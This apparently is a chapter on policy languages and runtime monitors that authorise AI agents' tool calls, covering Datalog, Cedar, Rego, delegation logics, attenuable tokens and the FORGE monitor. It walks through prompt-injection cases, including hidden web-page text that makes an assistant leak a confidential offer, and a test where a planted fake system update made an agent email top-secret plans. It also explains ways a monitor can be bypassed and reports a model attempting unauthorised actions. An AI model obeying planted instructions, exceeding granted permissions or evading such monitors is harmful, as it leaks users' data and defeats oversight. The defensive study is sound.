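| | Condition without "not" | Condition with "not" |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule that allows** | may wrongly refuse | may wrongly permit |
| **Rule that denies** | may wrongly permit | may wrongly refuse |

A rule from Palumbo and colleagues denies a call to a protected service if there is no record of approval. It belongs in the bottom right cell, so a lost approval record blocks the call. Ana's company could get the same protection by dropping left_company and adding employed(R) to the conditions of rule 3. An incomplete personnel record would then cause a refusal. But this wouldn't have helped when the department forgot to record Ben's departure, because it would also have forgotten to delete employed(ben).

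### Letting the policy settle conflicts

Denial doesn't have to override permission. In 1997, most access-control systems had one convention built in, and a company that needed another had to write it into its applications. Jajodia, Samarati and Subrahmanian (1997), in *A Logical Language for Expressing Authorizations*, moved the convention into the policy. Their language has a fixed set of relations that build on one another:

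1. **cando** holds the permissions and prohibitions that an administrator writes down.
2. **dercando** holds what follows from these, for example when members of a group inherit the group's permissions.
3. **do** holds what remains after the policy has settled any conflicts.
4. **grant** holds the final answer for a particular user with the roles that user has active.

Suppose staff may send from a team account, trainees may not, and Ana belongs to both groups. An administrator can choose among four ways to write the rules for "do":

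| Convention | Result for Ana |
|---|---|
| No conflicts | The system reports an error |
| Denials take precedence | Refused |
| Permissions take precedence | Allowed |
| Nothing takes precedence | The two cancel out, and the rules for "grant" must supply a default |

Each convention takes two or three lines to write, and different resources can have different conventions. For example, one file can be closed to everyone without a permission while another is open to everyone without a prohibition. Every policy in the language is a Datalog program with stratified negation, and the time a check takes is proportional to the number of rules. Administrators can also write rules that report an error if a request is both granted and denied, or neither.

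Short rules can still be wrong. Jajodia and colleagues want to prevent the same clerk from submitting, approving and paying an order, but their printed rule lists approving twice and leaves out paying. It would therefore report an error for a clerk who had only submitted and approved an order.

Bertino, Catania and colleagues (2003), in *A Logical Framework for Reasoning about Access Control Models*, object that the 1997 language derives permissions before it settles conflicts. Suppose Ana may use the team account, and a rule derives from this that her assistant may use it too. If a prohibition then cancels Ana's permission, the assistant's permission can survive. Bertino and colleagues settle conflicts first and derive permissions afterwards. This order is safer for agents, since much of an agent's authority comes from its user's.

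Their framework is also more general. It uses Datalog extended with classes, so that users, roles and running programs can all be kinds of subject. It can represent several families of access control, including those in which owners decide who has access, those with fixed security levels and those based on roles. It also drops the requirement for layers, so a policy like the circular pair has two valid sets of permissions, and the administrator picks one. This freedom is useful for comparing access-control models, which is the framework's purpose. It is less useful to a decision point, because picking between the two sets means deciding whether to allow the request, which the policy should already determine.

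### An SELinux policy in 335 lines

Hashimoto and colleagues tested whether logic rules can replace a large working policy by restating an SELinux policy in a language they designed. Its statements resemble English and translate directly into Datalog. A rule can cover everything with a certain label, and one label can inherit another's permissions, so a manager automatically gets whatever permissions a floor leader has.

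| | Lines | Printed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original SELinux source | 6,524 | 133 |
| Logic rules, capability style | 335 | 95 |
| Logic rules, access-list style | 356 | 96 |

The number of lines fell by about 95%, but the number of pages fell by only 28 or 29%. Lines in the logic version are very long, with fewer than four to a page compared with about 49 in the original. Hashimoto and colleagues explain that a single rule collects many values in its conditions. They find individual rules harder to read in their version, but the policy as a whole easier to survey. They recommend direct listing for a small number of unrelated rules, and logic rules when many decisions share the same procedure. Judged by page count, which better reflects how much text an administrator has to read, the improvement is useful but modest.

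Hashimoto and colleagues also put the same 15,100,162 queries to SELinux and to the Datalog version. The answers differed on only 7,879, or about 0.05%. That rate is low mainly because neither system returned any permissions in 14,216,639 of the matching cases. In the other 875,644, both returned the same permissions. Among the queries where at least one system returned permissions, the mismatch was therefore about 0.9%. They attribute the mismatches to labels that the system creates while running and to how their test passed these labels to the policy. They don't report whether the Datalog version gave too much or too little access in those cases, which an administrator would want to know before switching.

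The two styles in the table correspond to the rows and columns of Lampson's access matrix. In the capability style, a rule fixes the principal and leaves the resource as a variable. In the access-list style, a rule fixes the resource and leaves the principal as a variable:

```
permitted(assistant, Op, Res) :- ...
permitted(P, Op, ana_account) :- ...
```

Both kinds of rule add to the same relation, so one policy can contain both. An administrator can also query the relation by principal or by resource, regardless of how the policy's author wrote the rules. The query permitted(assistant, Op, Res) returns everything the assistant may do, and permitted(P, Op, ana_account) returns everyone who may use Ana's sending account.

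Capabilities and access lists are therefore the same kind of policy, at least as far as the contents of the table go. Datalog can't supply the other property of a capability, which is that holding the reference carries the right to use it. Hardy's remedy for confused deputies depended on that property. A decision point that evaluates capability-style rules still has to establish who is making the request and on whose behalf.

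### Rego, Cedar and relationship graphs

Companies that write policies today mostly use other languages than plain Datalog. Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, an open-source decision engine. Cedar comes from Amazon Web Services. Relationship graphs are the networks of stored records that Zanzibar and OpenFGA search. All of them can express Ana's reporting chain, but in different ways:

| | Reporting chain of any length | Condition such as "amount below 200" | New relations for other rules to use |
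|---|---|---|---|
| **Datalog** | recursive rule | needs an extension for comparing numbers | yes |
| **Rego** | built-in function | yes | yes, unless recursive |
| **Cedar** | built-in test on a hierarchy that the application supplies | yes | no |
| **Relationship graph** | follows stored relations | not in Zanzibar's basic check | yes, from other relations |

Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language* describes Rego as inspired by Datalog and extended to nested documents, the form in which most web services exchange data. A Rego rule can therefore look inside a tool call for its recipient or its amount. But Rego forbids recursive rules, and Open Policy Agent's *rego_recursion_error* gives the reason, that evaluation should always finish. Pure Datalog can afford recursion because its rules never create new values, whereas Rego has arithmetic and text functions that do. Rule 2 would thus produce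 an error in Rego, and the author has to use a built-in function instead:

```
default allow := false

allow if {
    input.recipient in input.named
    input.recipient in graph.reachable(data.managers, {input.user})
}
```

Here data.managers gives each person's manager, and the function collects everyone reachable from the user. In an example in Open Policy Agent's *Graphs*, the result includes the starting point, so this version would also let the assistant email Ana herself. That is harmless here but would matter in a rule that required a manager's approval. Styra, a company that offers tools for Open Policy Agent, warns that the function can be slow on large sets of relationships because Rego prepares the whole set before each call. Styra also shows how to pass the search to a database instead.

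In Rego, a comparison with a missing value is undefined rather than true or false, even when the operator is `!=`. Suppose a policy denies an email if `input.status != "employed"`. If the request contains no status, the condition doesn't hold, so the policy doesn't deny the email. The condition `not input.status == "employed"` looks equivalent but is safe, because `not` succeeds when the comparison is undefined, so the policy denies the email.

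In Cedar, refusal by default and the precedence of denials are part of the language, so no author can forget them. Ana's policy looks like this:

```
permit(principal == Agent::"assistant",
       action == Action::"SendEmail",
       resource)
when {
    context.named.contains(context.recipient) &&
    context.user in context.recipient
};
```

The word "in" tests whether the recipient is above the user in a hierarchy. The application has to supply that hierarchy, with Ben as Ana's parent and Dana as Ben's. As with the Rego function, the test also succeeds if the recipient is the user. A Cedar policy can't define a relation such as "chain" for other policies to use, so if the company wants a second kind of chain, such as one through project leads, its programmers have to prepare the data for it.

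Cutler and colleagues accepted these limits because they make Cedar faster and let software analyse policies exactly. On three example applications, they found Cedar 28.7 to 35.2 times faster than OpenFGA and 42.8 to 80.8 times faster than Rego. Most of the researchers worked at Amazon, which develops Cedar. The tests used randomly generated data, so the gaps may differ in other applications.

Cedar can also wrongly permit a request when data is missing. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that if a policy causes an error, the engine ignores that policy and decides from the others. Suppose the company adds a policy that forbids emails to anyone whose record has the status "left", but the application doesn't supply Ben's record. Looking up his status causes an error, so the engine ignores the prohibition. The permission above still applies, because the test for Ana's chain needs only Ana's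 record, and the email goes to Ben. Cedar has a validator that catches many such errors before anyone uses the policy, but its guarantee assumes that the application supplies the records that the policy and the request refer to.

Relationship graphs suit policies about who belongs to what. *DADL* (2026) describes a tool layer for company agents that uses OpenFGA. Each tool carries a label such as "read", "dangerous" or "pii" (personal information), and the layer checks the caller's role against the label. An administrator can write one policy for "pii" that covers every tool with that label, including tools added later. If an agent runs a script labelled "read" that calls a tool labelled "dangerous", the layer checks that call separately, so the script's label doesn't authorise it.

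Genovese, Garg and Rispoli point out in *Labeled Goal-directed Search in Access Control Logic* that Datalog-based access languages leave out "or" between statements and don't allow an if-then statement as a condition. They argue that no Datalog-based access-control logic can express, for example, a policy under which a user shares a picture with her family only if none of them is a friend of one of her colleagues. These restrictions ensure that a request can always be decided in polynomial time. The richer logic they propose has a much worse worst-case time in theory, though it ran quickly on a simple policy typical of real ones.

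With stratified negation, two rules come close:

```
risk :- family(X), colleague(Y), friend(Y, X).
access(X) :- family(X), not risk.
```

The richer logic requires a proof that no colleague is a friend of anyone in the family, whereas the Datalog version requires only that no such friendship is recorded. If the friend list is incomplete, the Datalog version may let the picture reach the colleague.

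## Rules for acting on someone else's behalf

Plain Datalog does not record who stated a fact. Once named(ana, ben) is in the database, the engine uses it the same way whether Ana's mail program or a stranger put it there. This works as long as one company supplies all the facts and protects the database. But suppose Ana tells the mail service that her assistant may send mail in her name, and the assistant then tells it that a second agent, which writes summaries, may do so too. The mail service now has to record who made each statement, and it needs rules for whose statements to accept on which subjects.

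### "Says" and "speaks for"

The usual way to write such rules dates from 1993, when *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems*, by Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, set out a logic that attributes statements to principals. The formula "*A* says *s*" means that principal *A* has made statement *s*. To conclude from this that *s* is true, the mail service also needs the formula "*A* controls *s*", which is short for "if *A* says *s*, then *s*". An access control list is a list of these "controls" formulas. If *s* is the command to send a message and the list contains "Ana controls *s*", the service carries out the command when Ana says *s*.

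A third formula, "*A* speaks for *B*", means that whenever *A* says something, *B* says it too. This connects people to cryptographic keys. The mail service receives only messages signed with some key *K*. If an authority it trusts has certified that *K* speaks for Ana, the service can infer "Ana says *s*" from "*K* says *s*", and then infer *s*.

An agent can act for a person in several ways, and the logic keeps them apart:

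| Form | What the service knows when a request arrives |
|---|---|
| Assistant speaks for Ana | The request counts as Ana's own (impersonation) |
| Assistant quoting Ana | The assistant reports that Ana wants this, without proof that she appointed it |
| Assistant for Ana | The assistant reports that Ana wants this, and she has appointed it (delegation) |
| Assistant and Ana | Each has made the request separately (acting jointly) |

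Delegation takes three steps:

1. Ana signs a certificate that makes the assistant her delegate.
2. The assistant sends the mail service this certificate and a message of the form "Ana says *s*", signed with its own key.
3. The service checks both signatures, concludes that "assistant for Ana" says *s*, and looks for that compound name on its access list.

The compound name is a principal in its own right, so it can have fewer or more permissions than Ana. Abadi and colleagues give an example of each. A file server might refuse a workstation known to be malicious, even though the user has logged in to it. It might also let a trusted machine read a file that the user may only run, because the machine will run the file without showing her its contents.

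The full logic is too slow for a decision point, since deciding one request can take exponential time. Abadi and colleagues therefore restricted what an access list may contain so that a simple algorithm could decide requests. Another problem is that an assistant that "speaks for" Ana does so on every subject. In *Delegation Logic*, Li, Grosof and Feigenbaum consider this too coarse for access control. Ana can limit herself to a role before delegating, such as "Ana as mail sender", but then somebody has to set up a role for every limit she might want.

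### Delegation Logic

Delegation Logic, published in 2003, extends Datalog so that every statement has an issuer and a delegation can cover a single kind of statement. The mail service might have this rule:

```
mail delegates mayEmail(?Agent, ben)^2 to ana.
```

If Ana says that an agent may email Ben, the mail service now accepts her statement. The 2 is the delegation depth. At depth 1, the service would accept only statements from Ana herself. At depth 2, she can delegate the decision to one other party, such as the assistant. An asterisk in place of the number would remove the limit.

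The designers of SPKI, an earlier certificate system, considered limiting the number of delegation steps but dropped the idea because nobody could predict the right number. A user might, for example, need one more step to create a temporary key for a laptop. SPKI therefore allows either no further delegation or any amount of it. Li and colleagues reply that the laptop example supports numeric limits, because depth 2 covers the temporary key, whereas a yes-or-no setting would force the user to permit unlimited delegation. They admit that the user could instead use the extra step to delegate to another person. The SPKI designers' objection is probably stronger for agents, which may start helpers that start helpers of their own.

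A policy in Delegation Logic can also require several parties to agree. A bank can require approval from two of four named people, or from any two cashiers, with other rules defining who is a cashier. In a longer example, hospital M lets physicians read their own patients' records. It trusts known hospitals to identify physicians, and it accepts a new hospital if two known ones vouch for it. M knows hospitals B and C. Both vouch for A, but only B vouches for D. If A names Alice as Peter's physician and D names David, the intended result is that Alice may read Peter's record and David may not.

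As printed, the program refuses Alice as well, because its rule for reading records requires "isPhysician" but the hospitals' statements use "isPhysicianOf", and nothing connects the two. A rule whose condition never holds is still valid, so an engine needn't report an error.

### SecPAL's three rules

Becker, Fournet and Gordon (2006), in *SecPAL*, point out a way around the depth limit. Suppose Alice lets Bob decide some question but not pass the decision on. Bob states that the answer is yes if a certain condition holds, and in a separate statement lets Charlie decide whether it holds. Charlie now decides Alice's question. This works in Delegation Logic because the count of delegation steps restarts at 1 whenever a rule produces a conclusion, however many steps its conditions took.

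SecPAL's own statements have the form "*A* says *fact* if *conditions*". A fact can itself grant the right to make statements, using "can say". Three rules determine what follows:

1. If *A* has issued "*fact* if *conditions*", *A* says each condition, and any limits on things like the time are met, then *A* says *fact*.
2. If *A* says that *B* can say *fact*, and *B* says *fact*, then *A* says *fact*.
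3. If *A* says that *B* can act as *C*, then whatever *A* says about *C*, *A* also says about *B*.

Each "can say" carries a 0 or an ∞. With 0, the proof that *B* says the fact cannot use rule 2 anywhere, so it rests entirely on *B*'s own statements. Bob's trick fails because the restriction also applies to the proof of his second condition. Nesting one "can say" inside another sets a limit of two or three steps.

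Suppose Ana lets the assistant email Ben and Dana from her account, and the assistant wants a summarising agent to send the summary to Ben:

```
(1) Mail says Ana can say∞ x can email r
(2) Ana says Assistant can email Ben
(3) Ana says Assistant can email Dana
(4) Ana says Assistant can say0 x can email r
      if Assistant can email r
(5) Assistant says Summariser can email Ben
      if currentTime() ≤ 09:30
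```

In statement 1, the mail service lets Ana decide who may send from her account. Statement 4 lets the assistant pass on any permission it has from her, but whoever receives one can't pass it on again. At 9:15 the summariser asks to email Ben:

| Line | Conclusion | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| a | Ana says Assistant can email Ben | rule 1, statement 2 |
| b | Ana says Assistant can say0 Summariser can email Ben | rule 1, statement 4 and line a |
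| c | Assistant says Summariser can email Ben | rule 1, statement 5 (it is before 9:30) |
| d | Ana says Summariser can email Ben | rule 2, lines b and c |
| e | Mail says Ana can say∞ Summariser can email Ben | rule 1, statement 1 |
| f | Mail says Summariser can email Ben | rule 2, lines e and d |

The service sends the message. If the summariser asks to email Dana, the service refuses, even though the assistant could have emailed Dana itself. The assistant's only statement about the summariser concerns Ben, so nothing can fill line c.

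Now suppose hidden text on the web page leads the assistant to issue "Summariser can email Stranger". Line c holds this time, but line a fails, since Ana never let the assistant email a stranger. The condition in statement 4 stops the attack. Without it, the assistant could give away permissions it doesn't have, because "can say" lets it decide who may send without checking its own rights. SecPAL can express attenuation, but the policy's author has to remember to include the condition.

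A limit on delegation depth controls whose statements count, but not whose text influences the decision. It can't stop Bob from asking Charlie in private and repeating the answer as his own. Nor can it stop the summariser from writing arbitrary text for the assistant to send.

### Rei and other languages for software agents

Researchers designed policy languages for software agents long before agents ran on language models. In Rei, which Kagal (2002), in *Rei*, introduced, a policy consists of rights, prohibitions, obligations and dispensations, which are waivers of obligations. The agents' own messages can change it. *The Why and How of Delegations in Distributed Security Systems* explains the four kinds of message that do so:

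- A request asks another party for a right or an action.
- A delegation creates a right.
- A revocation removes a right, whether it came from the original policy or from a delegation.
- A cancellation withdraws an earlier request.

If Ana's assistant has no right to send mail, it can ask her for one, and nobody has to edit the mail service's policy. Ana replies with a delegation that applies while the assistant is working on her project. Before adding the right, the policy engine checks that Ana may delegate it and that the assistant meets her condition and any conditions set by earlier delegations in the chain.

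Rei separates the right to do something from the right to let others do it. A lab manager can be allowed to grant printer access without being allowed to print. Whether the manager can let others grant that access is a further right. Duties can also be transferred. If Ana owes Ben a summary and passes the job to the assistant, a Rei policy can release her from the duty, or make the assistant answerable to her while she remains answerable to Ben. It can also release her from writing the summary but require her to tell Ben who is now responsible.

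Rei also has two kinds of conditional delegation. Suppose Jane may delegate only if she is an employee. Under a "when" delegation, she must be an employee only at the moment she delegates, so everything she has delegated remains valid after she leaves. Under a "while" delegation, which is the default, her delegations lapse when she leaves.

KAoS, another system of the period, concentrated on conflicts between policies. *KAoS Policy and Domain Services*, by Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues, gives the example of a policy that forbids members of one group to send unencrypted messages to anyone outside it. If a lower-priority policy lets agents send any message, KAoS removes the forbidden part from that policy and keeps the rest. Administrators see the result in a graphical tool, so they don't have to read the markup, which takes about 40 lines for the policy on unencrypted messages.

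### Tokens that a holder can only narrow

Attenuation can also be built into the access token, so that nobody has to remember a condition like the one in statement 4. Macaroons, which researchers at Google introduced in 2014, are tokens that any holder can restrict without contacting the service that issued them. They depend on HMAC, a function that turns a key and a text into a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the key. For Ana's errand the steps are:

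1. The mail service has a secret key *k*. It writes an identifier *id* for Ana's token, computes *s*₀ = HMAC(*k*, *id*), and gives her program *id* and *s*₀.
2. Ana's program adds the restriction *c*₁, "the recipient is Ben or Dana". It computes *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, *c*₁) and gives the assistant *id*, *c*₁ and *s*₁, but not *s*₀.
3. The assistant's program adds *c*₂, "the recipient is Ben and the time is before 9:30". It computes *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, *c*₂) and gives the summariser *id*, *c*₁, *c*₂ and *s*₂.
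4. When the summariser calls send_email, the mail service starts from *k* and computes the whole series again. If the result equals *s*₂, nobody has altered the restrictions, and the service tests each one against the call.

An email to Ben at 9:15 passes both restrictions, and one to Dana fails the second. The summariser can't remove *c*₂, because it would need *s*₁, which it never received. It can add a restriction such as "the recipient is a stranger", but then no email would pass.

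Whoever checks a macaroon needs *k*, and anyone with *k* can also create new ones. This is fine for a single mail service but awkward if many services have to accept the same token. Biscuit, an open-source token format, uses public-key signatures instead, so a service can check a token without being able to make one. A Biscuit token is a series of blocks, each of which can contain Datalog facts, rules and checks. The assistant's block might read:

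```
check if recipient("ben@example.com");
check if time($t), $t <= 2026-12-07T09:30:00Z;
```

To add this block, the assistant's program creates a new key pair, then uses the private key that came with the token to sign the block together with the new public key. It replaces the old private key with the new one and passes the token on. The mail service verifies the signatures from the first block to the last and adds facts about the call, such as its recipient and the time. It allows the call only if every check in every block succeeds and one of its own "allow" rules applies.

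Holders can add Datalog facts, but by default, facts from an added block don't count towards the checks in earlier blocks or the service's own rules. Suppose a dishonest holder adds a block containing the fact recipient("ben@example.com") and then tries to write to someone else. The false fact could satisfy only checks from its own block, and the holder was free to leave those checks out.

### Delegation on top of an existing graph

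Many companies already store permissions as a graph of relationships, as Zanzibar and OpenFGA do. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, show how to add agents to such a graph without rewriting the rules for people. An agent may view a document if two conditions hold:

- A chain of valid delegations leads to the agent from a person who may view the document.
- The agent has an active session in a scope that covers the document. (A scope here is an area of work, such as a project or department.)

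A delegation in the chain can have an expiry time or other conditions, which OpenFGA evaluates at each check. Ibrahim and Li prove that the graph gives an agent a permission only when, at that moment, a person holds that permission and both a valid chain and a suitable session exist.

The proof doesn't establish that the person whose permission it relies on is the person the agent is working for. Suppose Ana may view the salary folder and Carl may not, and both have delegated to the company's one assistant, which has a session in the right scope. When Carl asks for the folder, the check tests only whether the assistant may view it. The check finds the delegation chain from Ana and allows the request, making the assistant a confused deputy. A company can prevent this by giving the assistant a separate identity for each user. A delegation in the published schema also doesn't record which permission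 it passes on. If Ana can both view and edit a folder, an agent in her chain can do both unless a condition or a narrower scope prevents it.

Ibrahim and Li measured the cost on synthetic data modelled on Google Drive and Slack. These are the smallest and largest cases of each:

| Case | Stored relations, before and after | Median check time | Mean check time | Median time to record a delegation |
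|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive, smallest | 120 → 150 | × 1.10 | × 1.10 | 5.2 ms |
| Drive, largest | 766,600 → 786,300 | × 1.30 | × 2.20 | 9.4 ms |
| Slack, smallest | 90 → 120 | × 1.00 | × 1.01 | 4.5 ms |
| Slack, largest | 373,300 → 386,700 | × 1.22 | × 2.16 | 5.2 ms |

Even in the largest case, the median check took less than 7 milliseconds, but the mean rose much more than the median, so a minority of checks became much slower. The results aren't entirely comparable, because the operations on the original graphs were all checks, while a fifth of those on the extended graphs recorded new delegations. The longest chains had only a few links.

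### What a system must remember

Suppose the company lets Ana use a team account, and she delegates that access to the assistant. In a second case, the company has also given the assistant access directly. The same parties have access in both cases, and a map of who can reach whom through delegations would be identical. If the company withdraws Ana's access, the assistant loses its own in the first case but keeps it in the second. A system that stored only current permissions would lack the information to distinguish the two cases.

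*ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much information a system has to store. With *N* people and agents below the company and one permission, it needs about *N* bits if nobody can ever withdraw the permission, because it only has to record who has access. If withdrawal is possible, the requirement grows with *N*², since each of the *N* parties could have received the permission from any of *N* sources. For 100 parties, that means up to 10,000 bits (a little over a kilobyte) instead of 100. A database can easily hold this, so the result is mainly a warning against keeping a summary in place of the records, as language-model agents often do with their own history.

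Choi and colleagues tested models on pairs of stories like the two above, where the same withdrawal calls for opposite answers, and gave credit only if the model got both right. GPT-5.6 solved 30 of 32 pairs from the full history and none from a 256-token summary. The zero was unavoidable, because the two summaries in each pair were identical. A test in which models kept their own notes as events arrived is more informative:

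| Model | Pairs solved from its own notes | Pairs solved from an exact record |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 57 of 96 | 94 of 96 |
| Gemma 4 | 61 of 96 | 88 of 96 |

The exact record would have fitted in the space allowed for the notes. Part of the gap may come from the prompts, which described the exact record as complete but the notes as possibly incomplete. In a separate test, Qwen attempted eight unauthorised actions in each of two runs. All eight took effect when the permission check was only advisory. None did when the check could block them, though the model's answers were no better.

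### When Ana loses her own right

Suppose Ana delegates to the assistant at 9:00 and the assistant delegates to the summariser at 9:05. At 9:10 the company suspends her right to use her sending account. At 9:15 the summariser tries to email Ben. What happens depends on how the company recorded the delegations:

| Method | The call at 9:15 |
|---|---|
| Access list with compound names | Allowed, unless someone has also removed the compound entry |
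| SecPAL statements | Refused only if the mail service has withdrawn statement 1 |
| Rei, "while" delegation on condition that Ana has the right | Refused |
| Rei, "when" delegation on the same condition | Allowed |
| Macaroon or Biscuit as described | Allowed until 9:30 |
| Delegation over a relationship graph | Refused, unless someone else with access also has a chain to the summariser |

In the SecPAL example, an administrator who suspends Ana would naturally delete the statement that lets her send. This doesn't block the derivation, which relies instead on the statement that lets her decide who else may send. Adding "if Ana is an active user" to statement 1 fixes this, because line e then fails as soon as the mail service stops issuing the statement that she is active. Biscuit tokens can have a similar safeguard. If a token's first block requires the fact active("ana"), and the mail service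 supplies that fact only while it is true, every narrowed copy inherits the requirement. However, the service then has to look up Ana's status on each call, which self-contained tokens were meant to avoid.

Suppose the suspension was a mistake and the company lifts it at 9:20. Choi and colleagues distinguish two ways of handling withdrawal. In one, the system removes only the company's grant to Ana, and her delegations stay on record without effect until she regains access. In the other, the withdrawal cascades, so the system also deletes every delegation that depended on that grant, and she has to delegate again. Cascading seems safer for agents, because Ana may have forgotten which ones were running, and an agent that regains access could resume work that nobody wants any more. The drawback is that she has to repeat some approvals after an honest mistake.

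A scheduled task shouldn't always stop when the person who scheduled it loses permission. If Ana had scheduled the company's payroll before changing jobs, her colleagues would want it to run, so a "when" delegation would suit them. The payroll is the company's business, and she only started it. But the email to Ben goes out in her name and implies that she stands behind it, so the permission to send it should end when hers does.

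## Rules that depend on what has already happened

A request can come from the right agent, on behalf of the right user, with arguments that every rule permits, and still be one to refuse. Suppose the page Ana wants summarised is a rival company's job advert. It gives the salary, so the assistant calls:

```
send_email("ben@example.com", "They pay 84,000 for this job.")
```

Now suppose the advert gives no salary, but the page contains hidden instructions for AI assistants to take the figure from the user's own files. The assistant opens offer.txt, Ana's confidential job offer from the same company, finds 84,000 and makes exactly the same call. The email now gives Ana's manager a figure from her confidential offer instead of one from a public advert.

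A decision point that receives only the agent, the user and the arguments can't distinguish the two calls, so it must allow both or refuse both. Requiring trusted arguments doesn't help, because the body of a summary must be allowed to come from a web page. The decision must depend on what the assistant read beforehand. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives a similar rule, which forbids an action if the agent has read a finance document earlier in the session. A component that evaluates each request separately doesn't have that information.

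### FORGE's graph of events

FORGE, the Datalog monitor that Palumbo and colleagues first posted in February 2026 under the name PCAS, keeps a record of this kind. Each message, proposed tool call and tool result is an event. FORGE stores the events in a graph, where an edge from one event to another means that the earlier event may have influenced the later one. It can't be more definite, because nobody can tell from a model's output which parts of the input mattered. The edges follow fixed conventions:

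- When a model produces a message or a tool call, FORGE draws an edge to it from every message in the model's input.
- When a tool returns a result, FORGE draws an edge from the call to the result.
- When one agent passes information to another, FORGE links the message that came in to the message that goes out.

The attacked run produces this graph:

| Event | What happens | Edges from |
|---|---|---|
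| e1 | Ana asks for the summary and names Ben | – |
| e2 | The model calls read_page | e1 |
| e3 | The page's text arrives, including the hidden instruction | e2 |
| e4 | The model calls read_file("offer.txt") | e1, e2, e3 |
| e5 | The file's contents arrive | e4 |
| e6 | The model proposes the email to Ben | e1, e2, e3, e4, e5 |

The honest run has no e4 or e5. Palumbo and colleagues define an action's backward slice as the part of the graph from which a path leads to that action. If *a* is the proposed action and *G* the graph so far, the policy *P* returns a decision *P*(*a*, slice(*a*, *G*)), which is either "allow" or "deny". Events with no path to the action don't affect the decision.

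### Deriving the refusal

FORGE turns the graph into Datalog facts. There is one fact for each edge, such as edge(e3, e6), and others describe single events, such as untrusted(e3), secret(e5) and sends_to(e6, ben). Its example policy has recursive relations for untrusted influence and for secret content. Adapted to Ana's errand, the rules are:

```
(1) tainted(E)    :- untrusted(E).
(2) tainted(E)    :- edge(D, E), tainted(D).
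(3) has_secret(E) :- secret(E).
(4) has_secret(E) :- edge(D, E), has_secret(D).
(5) deny(E)       :- sends_to(E, R), tainted(E),
                     has_secret(E), not cleared(R).
```

An event is tainted if its own content is untrusted or if a tainted event may have influenced it. Secret content spreads in the same way. Rule 5 refuses an email that both kinds of material may have influenced, unless the recipient is cleared to see the secret. The refusal follows in these steps:

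| Line | Conclusion | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| a | tainted(e3) | rule 1, because the page is untrusted |
| b | tainted(e6) | rule 2, line a and edge(e3, e6) |
| c | has_secret(e5) | rule 3, because the file is secret |
| d | has_secret(e6) | rule 4, line c and edge(e5, e6) |
| e | deny(e6) | rule 5, lines b and d, and no fact cleared(ben) |

In the honest run the engine still derives tainted(e6), because the summary comes from a web page. But nothing secret has entered the graph, so the engine can't derive line d and the email goes out.

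The rules also work unchanged over longer chains. If the assistant gives the file to a second agent and gets back a paraphrase, the path from the file to the email grows by a few edges, and rule 4 still covers it. An author can also put conditions on individual steps, for example so that influence stops at a text Ana has checked.

Rule 5 requires both kinds of influence because the assistant could never email a summary of a web page if untrusted influence were enough, and Ana couldn't ask it to send Ben a passage from a private file if secret content were enough. Requiring both means the rule doesn't catch an assistant that opens the wrong private file by mistake, with no untrusted text involved.

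It also misses the fake invoice. When the hidden text contains only an instruction to email Ben and tell him to approve an invoice, the assistant opens no secret file. The graph contains Ana's request, the page and the email, with the same edges and labels as for an honest summary. A rule would have to check the content of the email to distinguish the two cases.

### Checking before the tool runs

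FORGE evaluates the rules before each action takes effect:

1. A wrapper around the agent's tool-calling functions holds the call. FORGE adds similar wrappers to common libraries for making web requests, in case a tool contacts a service directly.
2. The wrapper records the call's connections to earlier events and sends the policy engine the call, with proof of the agent's identity.
3. The engine has its own copy of the graph. Updates carry sequence numbers, and the engine waits until its copy includes everything the call depends on.
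4. If the policy allows the call, the tool runs and its result becomes a new event.
5. If the policy denies the call, the tool doesn't run. The agent receives an explanation, for instance that the email would send out sensitive data influenced by untrusted input, and can try something else.

With 32 agents running at once, the median decision took 0.19 milliseconds measured at the server and 0.72 milliseconds measured at the agent. Both times are negligible compared with a call to a language model. A refused call adds more overhead, because the model has to read the explanation and plan again.

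### What the guarantee depends on

FORGE guarantees that the policy allowed every action that runs, given the action's backward slice at that moment. This holds even if an attacker controls the model completely, but only under two conditions, which Palumbo and colleagues call complete mediation and faithful observation.

Complete mediation is Anderson's old requirement that no request bypasses the monitor. Agent code breaks this requirement if it writes directly to a network connection instead of using a library that FORGE has wrapped. Text that reaches the user without a tool call also bypasses the monitor. For example, if a hidden instruction makes the assistant recommend a particular hotel in its final answer, the monitor has no action to block.

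Faithful observation means that the graph and the facts match what happened. Palumbo and colleagues give the example of a tool that starts several tasks at once. If one task sends a message that FORGE hasn't recorded yet, the engine may decide from an incomplete graph. A missing edge is dangerous here because rule 5 is a deny rule. Without edge(e5, e6), the engine can't derive has_secret(e6), so the email goes out. A wrong label has the same effect, for example if nobody has marked offer.txt as secret.

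Some of the facts that rules depend on come from a language model, which makes them less reliable. In a trial with OpenClaw, a personal agent framework, a manager's agent asked another agent when a man named Alex was free. The reply mentioned doctor's appointments and dinner with his parents. A rule barred replies that gave reasons for his absence, and a language model classified this reply as doing so, so FORGE refused to deliver it. The agent then rewrote it to give only the times. A cleverly worded reply could get past that check, and FORGE would then apply the rule correctly to a false fact. Palumbo and colleagues consider the check's error rate under attack an open problem.

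### A planted instruction and a secret file

Palumbo and colleagues tested a scenario close to Ana's with GPT-4.1-mini, which could list files, read them and send email. The files had four classification levels, from unclassified to top secret. Recipients had clearances too, and outside addresses counted as unclassified. The user asked for a summary of one company's conflicts of interest. The file about that company ended with a fake system update, which contained an instruction to send top-secret merger plans to an outside address and a claim that the head of security had approved an audit.

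With only a written instruction against leaking, the agent sent the plans in all five runs. Under each of three FORGE policies, it leaked them in none of five:

| Policy | What FORGE blocked in the five attacked runs |
|---|---|
| Clearance levels, agent cleared for top secret | 9 emails |
| Clearance levels, agent cleared for secret | 9 file listings and 2 emails |
| No outside email after both untrusted and sensitive input | 6 emails |

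The clearance policies forbid reading above the agent's level and sending information down to people with less clearance. The last policy is the counterpart of rule 5. In each configuration, the agent also had a legitimate task, which was to email a summary of a secret quarterly report to a colleague with sufficient clearance, and it completed the task every time. When it was cleared only for secret files, it first requested a top-secret listing, was refused, and tried again at its own level.

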